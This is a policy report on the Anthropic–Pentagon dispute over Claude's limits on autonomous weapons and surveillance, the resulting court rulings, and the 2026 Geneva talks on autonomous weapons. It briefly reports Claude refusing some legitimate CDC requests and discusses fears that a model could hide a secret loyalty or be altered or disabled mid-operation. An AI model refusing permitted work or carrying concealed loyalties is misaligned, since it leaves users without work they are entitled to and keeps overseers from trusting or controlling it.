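American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes terms that allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the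 Pentagon used Claude.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

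The clause could allow a weapon that chooses its own targets, even though soldiers have to obey the law. The United States interprets the law of war in a way that could make such a weapon lawful, and Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit one. The Pentagon could also loosen its own policy later without asking the supplier.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from sensitive contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

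### Why Anthropic refused

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two restrictions. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He described partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, as vital to the defence of democracy. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as taking people out of the loop entirely, "may prove critical for our national defense".

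He objected to supplying them now. He thought that current AI models were not reliable enough, that the guardrails such weapons needed did not yet exist, and that without proper oversight the weapons could not be relied on to match the judgment of professional troops. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

Amodei's position is closer to that of Simpson and Müller, who wanted regulators to set a required level of reliability, than to a moral ban. If tests showed that a model made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, and the guardrails were in place, Amodei's stated reasons would no longer apply, but Peter Asaro would still object to letting the model decide whom to kill.

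Amodei did not say how reliable a model would have to be, or who should measure its reliability. A model that chose 1,000 targets a day and was right about 99 per cent of them would still be wrong about ten. Human analysts might do better or worse, and his statement does not show whether he would accept that error rate. The Pentagon could fairly complain that it did not know what would satisfy the company. Still, Anthropic probably knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, and its caution has some support from the crisis simulations in which models changed their advice with the wording of a question.

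The restriction was also narrower than it appeared in the public argument. A large model like Claude normally runs in a data centre and would be hard to fit into a small drone, so its most likely role in an autonomous weapon would be in command software that assigns targets to many drones. If an officer approved each of Claude's recommended targets after a glance, the attacks would not be fully autonomous by Amodei's definition. His statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses Anthropic supported, so the company had no general objection to decision-support systems like those American commanders used against Iran.

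### The Pentagon's case

The government's main argument was that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that the president and the Pentagon should control military operations, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Even people who like Anthropic's limits might object if another supplier used the same power to stop the army from defending an ally that its owner disliked.

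Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The dispute was whether a company makes such a decision when it declines to sell a product for one purpose. If the Pentagon can buy a similar product elsewhere, declining looks like an ordinary refusal of business. If only one company's model is good enough, its refusal starts to work as a veto. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto, but he had also told the company that he had many other suppliers.

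The second argument was about what might happen during an operation. In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack may have only a minute or two to respond.

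Michael was also worried because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

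The evidence goes against Michael's fear of sabotage, at least for models the Pentagon already has. In the California case, the government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon tests each replacement before using it. The government's lawyers argued instead that a new version could contain changes those tests would miss. Associated Press' *Judge* (2026) reports that they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. This worry is reasonable, much like the fear that someone could hide a secret loyalty in a military AI, but it applies to every supplier. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

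A more ordinary failure seems more likely. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Similar refusals in a military headquarters could lead to deaths even if no one intended harm. However, the refusals at the CDC came from the model and its safeguards, so deleting a sentence from a contract would not prevent them.

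The Pentagon's case is more convincing on the practical problem of definitions. People disagree about what counts as fully autonomous, as with the drones sent against a tank formation that scatters. Under Anthropic's terms, officers would have to interpret the company's definition as well as the law and the directive. If a command system combined software from five suppliers with five definitions, the strictest could end up applying to the whole system. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in the case, also stressed the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). These problems are a good reason to put the limits in law, where they would be the same for everyone, rather than to drop them.

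Anthropic said the restrictions had not affected a single government mission, and according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was about who could decide whether Claude would be used for those purposes in the future.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI published part of the agreement, which allowed all lawful uses. The Pentagon also agreed not to use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control.

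That clause adds little to the directive, which does not require a person to approve each attack. If the Pentagon relaxes its policy, the clause may weaken too. OpenAI also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud and keep control of its own safety software. This makes it hard to run the models inside a drone that must work without a connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to drones over a network. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI had just won the customer that his company was losing, but the weakness of the clause gives his criticism some support.

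Many people in the industry sided with Anthropic. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a 2026 brief in which employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, asked the court to protect their competitor's limit. Google's employees had persuaded their own company to adopt a limit in 2018.

Despite their support, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers by September, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. One company's refusal can delay a customer, but it will rarely prevent a weapon from being built if a competitor can supply something similar. Like the rival armies that Altmann and Sauer described, each company has less reason to hold back if it expects the others not to.

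### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts, with conflicting results so far.

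| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
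| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld by 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the government's own documents. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth had also considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, and that it had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

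Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, thought Anthropic's motives were irrelevant under the 2018 law. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, he wrote that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company might have no remote switch, but pointed out that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. He took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

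Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulation" alongside sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, so she read the word as covering deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its contract terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Katsas's account of the motive fits the timing fairly well, because Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it security clearances and new work. Lin's account better explains the scale of the punishment. The federal housing finance regulator's director announced that it would stop using Claude, and a disagreement over a military contract is no reason for it to do so. The courts reviewed different actions, so both accounts could be partly right. Henderson's reading of the 2018 law seems safer. Almost every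 software company changes how its product works between versions, and if that is enough to make a company a security risk once it has refused a contract term, few suppliers could safely refuse one.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

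Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful, whether Claude is reliable enough to control one, or whether a person must approve each attack. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The Pentagon can still build an autonomous weapon with a competitor's model even if Anthropic wins everything it has asked for. A ruling against Anthropic will leave it without the military's business but will not require it to supply Claude for weapons.

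### The review of Directive 3000.09

While the lawsuits continued, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update its own rules, Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest publicly known version.

The memorandum also addresses Michael's fear of interference. According to Constantin, it bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on without the government's prior approval. A company could accept this rule and still refuse to supply autonomous weapons, which suggests that the Pentagon could have protected its operations without demanding permission for every lawful use. Lin found nothing in the record to show which less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered before designating Anthropic. Even under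 the rule, however, a supplier could refuse to provide the next version of its model.

It is hard to predict whether a new directive would be stricter. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to explain how narrow a "specific target group" must be, and how the directive classifies what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out actions in several steps. Clarifying the second point could extend senior review to command software that picks targets. But Hegseth's January order implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints. The Pentagon could loosen the rules considerably with a short edit, for example by adding attack drones to the weapons exempt from senior review.

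Such a change would affect existing projects. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. That reading may be too generous, since the directive allows senior officials to approve one. Some weapons in development could eventually count as offensive and fully autonomous, including Project Whiplash's armed jet skis.

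The Pentagon is also preparing to use autonomous weapons on a larger scale. In early October, Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, its planners received an internal memo with near-term deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Congress considers putting human judgment into law

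If Congress required human judgment by law, "any lawful use" would have to meet that requirement. Suppliers would have less need for their own restrictions, and the Pentagon could not remove the limit by rewriting a directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed such a law in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it completed on 10 June 2026.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the text as largely supportive of autonomous weapons. It would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review process into law, and require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It still would not define an appropriate level, but it lists features that the systems must have:

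- supervision by human operators, who receive adequate monitoring data;
- a way to intervene or end the operation;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The directive does not require every weapon to be recallable in flight, so a loitering munition that searches for radars could pass the Pentagon's review with no radio link. Under the Senate text, it would apparently need a link so that someone could supervise it and call it back. It is less clear whether the text would allow a munition that has a link but is meant to keep searching after the enemy jams it. The munition would comply if the law requires only that designers include a link, but not if someone must be able to intervene throughout the flight. Armies want autonomy largely because of jamming, so the choice between these requirements would matter more than the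 general phrase about judgment.

The records would help after an attack. In Libya, for example, a log of the Kargu-2's decisions might have settled whether it chose its own targets. The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that the armed forces could learn from them before a fault kills someone. The Pentagon's testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, even though it would have more to test.

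The text goes further on nuclear weapons than the policy statement Congress adopted in 2024. It would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a weaker version on 5 June. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets it decide most of the details. When Liang described the two drafts in the summer, only the committees had approved them, and it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would get through Congress. Both chambers would have to pass the same text before the president could sign it. Under the House version, the requirement for human judgment would remain in a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, as it has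 since 2012.

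## 2024 to November 2026: The draft rules and the decision in Geneva

Governments have been drafting international rules in Geneva since 2024, when Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts, gave delegates a first set of provisions. He kept revising this "rolling text" as they commented. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The parties to the CCW then had until November to decide whether to turn the result into a treaty.

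### Which weapons the rules would cover

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, defines lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as any "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, so the definition includes the radar-hunting Harpy. It also counts if its users employ it only to damage objects. SIPRI reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping the word "lethal". The clause about objects lets them keep it but removes most of its effect.

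The definition partly addresses Bondar and Mande's objection that officials think of a weapon as the thing that flies. Command software that picks targets and sends drones to hit them seems to be part of a functionally integrated combination. Lavender would still fall outside the definition.

By the last day of talks, the definition depended on what a system "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters, and that the Group had considered proposals framed in those terms and not adopted them. A ship's gun with an automatic mode therefore meets the definition even if the crew never switches that mode on. This definition is harder to evade than the Pentagon's, which depends partly on how crews use a weapon. It also restricts armies less than it seems to, because most of the weapons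 it covers would remain legal.

His explanation implies one exception, for a weapon sent against a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. The exception does not cover a weapon that finds its own targets within a class. It is very close to the Pentagon's "specific target group", and it leaves open the same question about what happens when the tanks scatter.

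### Prohibitions that mostly repeat the law

The December text prohibits attacks on civilians. It also prohibits weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, that nobody can direct at a military target, or that armies could not use lawfully for some other reason. States would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring these weapons, apart from the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures.

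All of this is existing law applied to a new kind of weapon. The most useful prohibition covers weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). Suppose a swarm of drones divides up targets in flight, and the commander cannot tell which of a dozen villages the drones will reach. Using the swarm there would be illegal, though using it at sea might be legal. But governments already disagree about what the law requires, so they would disagree about this rule too.

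### What people would have to do

The December text goes into more detail on the human role. It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and states should ensure this through five measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
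- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during use;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

The munition that searches a ten-kilometre square for radars for two hours would easily satisfy the draft rules. It would not need a radio link, because a self-destruct timer would satisfy the fourth measure. The US Senate's draft is stricter, since it would require that someone be able to intervene. The third measure would prevent the munition from attacking a radar just outside its square on the assumption that the commander would have approved. However, the text sets no numerical limits on area or duration, so a commander who wants to search an area the size of Lebanon for two days would only have to maintain that the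 effects are foreseeable.

The December text uses "must" mainly for what the law already clearly requires, and "should" for nearly all the practical measures. If states adopted it as a treaty as written, they would take on few new obligations. It could still have some influence, because courts and military lawyers would have an agreed list to consult when deciding what "feasible precautions" means for a drone.

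### Testing and accountability

Before deploying a weapon and throughout its service life, states should test it in realistic simulations, train its operators, and reduce bias in its data and automation bias. They should review its legality, and do so again after any change that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets, such as retraining its model.

Article 36 (2025) had complained early that year that the text did not clearly require users to understand a system and its likely effects, and that it did not deal with weapons that target people. The December version at least partly addresses the first complaint by saying that states should make sure people understand what a weapon can and cannot do. For weapons that target people, it has only the rules that apply to every weapon.

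The draft report of July 2026 went further on testing. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praises a paragraph in that draft requiring the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Engineers can show by testing that an image-recognition system is predictable and reliable in given conditions, and good logs can make a strike traceable. It is much harder to explain why a neural network classified one shape as a tank and another as a tractor. Presenting the adopted report, in den Bosch described the requirement more loosely, saying that people must be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

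The rules on accountability repeat the 2019 principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. They add that states must ensure individual accountability through a human chain of command and have internal procedures for investigating possible violations. This partly answers Sparrow's objection, but not for choices that nobody could have predicted. The military that fired would also be investigating itself, as happened after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, and most incidents create less public pressure to be candid than that one did.

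### What changed by September 2026

| Subject | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Can identify, select and engage targets | "Is capable of" doing so, apparently with an exception for specific groups that people have chosen |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Permitted targets | Military objects, within a defined perimeter | Restriction to military objects removed by July |
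| Legal review | States should conduct one | States must conduct one |
| Weapons that target people | No specific ban | No specific ban |

On the last day, Turkey limited the change on legal reviews, an apparent gain for supporters of a treaty. Its delegate said that "must" in the report reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state is already bound. The duty to review new weapons comes from Additional Protocol I. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, has not joined the protocol, so the stronger verb changes nothing for it.

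Austria told the preparatory meeting that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations, which it did not name, had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks in his newsletter *Spoiler Alert* and favours a treaty, blames the United States and Russia.

### Where the word "human" went

The rolling text combined the campaigners' "meaningful human control" with the American "judgment", but replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate", which reflected the American view. Delegates could accept the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that they were still debating its meaning in September 2025.

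By August 2026 the Red Cross was describing the draft requirement as "human judgement and control", without "context-appropriate". The word order then came into question. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the Group on 1 September, the campaigner Bonnie Docherty urged states to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control". On the last day the Turkish delegate spoke of "control and human judgment", and in den Bosch used the same order when he presented the report.

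The loss of "meaningful" probably matters most. An officer who approves a thousand targets at a glance has exercised a kind of judgment, but critics could use the word to argue that this was not enough. Without it, they have to show that the officer broke some other rule. The loss of "context-appropriate" matters less because, although armies can no longer cite the phrase to justify less human involvement, the amount required still depends on what it takes to comply with the law in the circumstances.

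The new word order could matter more than it appears to. "Human judgement and control" naturally means that a person exercises both. "Control and human judgment" leaves room for software to exercise the control, for example by turning a drone back at the edge of its area or blocking fire near a hospital, with all the human judgment made before launch. Roff and Moyes also accepted that another system might intervene in place of a person. But under the new wording, an army could call a weapon controlled because its software obeys set limits, even if no one is monitoring it.

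Turkey added that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods of that control.

### Two additions the Red Cross wanted

In August 2026 the ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but asked the Group to add two rules so that it would do more than restate existing law. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty.

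The Red Cross had proposed such a ban in 2021 and now found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. It also expected police forces to acquire them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. It warned that armed groups and criminals might get them too. The last two reasons would still apply even if the weapons became very good at recognising fighters.

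Even in a place with almost no civilians, such as the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, a sentry gun would have to distinguish a soldier who is running to surrender from one who is attacking. North Korean soldiers have defected by running across that zone.

The second addition, also a proposal from 2021, would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. The December text had limited them to "military objects", and the Red Cross treats the two wordings as the same rule. The rule would prohibit autonomous attacks on civilian objects that have become lawful targets, such as the Red Cross's example of a civilian bus that briefly carries troops.

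Suppose soldiers board a city bus at eight in the morning, which makes it a lawful target, and a commander launches a drone programmed to find it. The soldiers get off at 8.40. At nine the drone finds the bus, now full of commuters, recognises it correctly and attacks. Better image recognition would not prevent this, because the bus looks the same as it did an hour earlier.

The restriction would make autonomous weapons less useful to armies, because the weapons could not attack the ordinary vans and pick-up trucks that supply the front lines in Ukraine. A pilot could still attack these vehicles with a manually controlled drone, unless jamming had cut the link. The rule would also reduce the danger to civilians without removing it. In 2022 Ukrainian farmers used their tractors to tow away abandoned Russian tanks, and a drone designed to attack only tanks might have killed the farmers.

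Human Rights Watch also wanted a ban on weapons that target people, but told the Group that this could wait for treaty negotiations. Reopening the text in the final week may have looked risky when other governments wanted to remove parts of it. Neither of the Red Cross's additions was among the elements that in den Bosch listed when he presented the adopted report.

### Votes in New York and counts of supporters

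In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, which led to informal consultations in New York the following May. A year later it voted again, 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a text urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

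The United States supported the 2024 resolution but opposed the next two. In 2025 it also switched to opposing a separate resolution on military AI in general, which it feared would lead towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The 163 may include states that don't want a treaty, since an "instrument" can be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that support a binding one. More than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the campaign said that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument. At the CCW conference in November, it counted 98 that supported one or were open to negotiating it. All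 these figures come from campaigners, who have a reason to count generously, but even the lowest count in favour, the 66 parties ready to negotiate, is more than half of the 128 CCW parties.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol ready in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the responsible committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, also ending in a draft protocol.

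The conference opened on 16 November and was in trouble the same day, when Russia blocked the agenda. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. On the substance, Russia still considered existing law sufficient and the United States still preferred voluntary norms, as the legal news site Jurist reports. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the mandate then shrinks as follows:

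1. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all the operative parts as disputed. One alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", and one alternative to "protocol" was "instrument or instruments".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.
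4. At about two in the morning the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. Russia reportedly still objected. By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The parties adopted that version on Saturday 21 November. The Group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government and its ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the decision a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result an "empty agreement".

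Thöni has a modest point. In 2021 the parties had asked the Group only to elaborate "possible measures", and now they want an instrument. The verb "elaborate" is also less of an obstacle than it seems from the argument over it. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention five years later. Unlike the Group, however, the cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty. The United States or Russia can block a recommendation for an autonomous weapons treaty in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

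### Whether to negotiate elsewhere

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments have done this before. At the CCW's 2006 conference, according to a United Nations record, an Austrian delegate regretted that five years of intensive work had produced no agreement on anti-vehicle mines. The conference also failed to start negotiations on a cluster munitions treaty. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a cluster munitions treaty 15 months later. Canada had led a similar process for the landmine treaty of 1997.

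Both treaties had some effect even on the major powers that stayed out. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016. But the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Governments that leave a treaty on a weapon as old as the mine when they feel threatened might also soon leave a treaty on drones they consider essential to their defence.

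The General Assembly could also adopt rules without consensus. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and within days the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could take the elements of September 2026 to the Assembly in the same way, but they had already weakened that text to satisfy the United States and Russia, and would presumably want to restore what they had given up.

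Stop Killer Robots has pointed to a less drastic option within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a protocol, and the UN secretary-general must call a conference if a majority agrees. That takes 65 parties, one fewer than the 66 that had said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text. But states must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so opponents would argue that they could still block its adoption.

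Staying with consensus makes sense if the major powers might eventually accept new limits, but their statements in 2026 give little reason to expect that. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and the United States wants voluntary guidelines. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an opinion article published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that the United States and China are both abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes. The most the CCW can get from these governments by 2028 is probably an agreement on good practice, such as testing, training and limits on area, which would still be worth having.

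A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could include the ban on targeting people, which has almost no chance of being adopted within it. The treaty would bind Belgium and New Zealand but not the Americans who fight alongside them, so allied commanders would have to work out which weapons they could use together. Fewer states might also join than have voted with the majority in New York. The United Kingdom, for example, did so in 2024 but considers the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject. Governments could try both routes at once, though small foreign ministries have few diplomats to spare, and some states would use the Geneva talks as a reason to stay out of the other negotiations.

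### Checking limits that lie in software

Countries worry that restrictions will bind only the side that obeys them, as Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* explains. The December text does little to reassure them, because it provides for no inspectors. States may voluntarily exchange information on their legal reviews, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. Each army investigates its own incidents.

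Outsiders could check some of the limits by examining the weapon. A 40-minute battery limits how long a drone can search, and an army can demonstrate a self-destruct timer to visitors. The target profile and the perimeter are harder to check because they are data that a technician can replace in minutes. Outsiders also cannot tell from the drone whether the officer who launched it thought about the people living inside the perimeter.

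In wartime the enemy in effect inspects an army's drones by collecting those that crash. If 1 per cent of the army's drones carry a forbidden target profile and the enemy recovers readable memory from 100 drones at random, the chance that at least one of the 100 has the profile is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). That is a respectable deterrent, but the figure is an upper estimate because an army that cheats can program its drones to erase their memory. Neutral governments may also disbelieve evidence from the enemy.

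Records could help with disputes about how weapons were used. For each attack, a weapon could log its limits, its sensor images and the name of the officer who launched it. The army would keep the log secret but send an international body a short code computed from it, which would no longer match if anyone altered the log. After a disputed strike, the army could hand over the log and prove that nobody had changed it since the code was sent. It could not prove that the original log was accurate, and if a drone exploded while out of radio contact, its last images would be lost.

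Many rules of war have no inspectors. States seem to have largely respected one such rule, the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, but armies had little need for those lasers. They would be much more tempted to cheat on limits to autonomy.

Investigators could not check a ban on weapons that target people just by looking for software that recognises human beings, because a careful army would install the same software so that its drones hold fire when civilians are near. The only difference between a lawful drone and a forbidden one could be a single instruction about what to do when a person comes into view.
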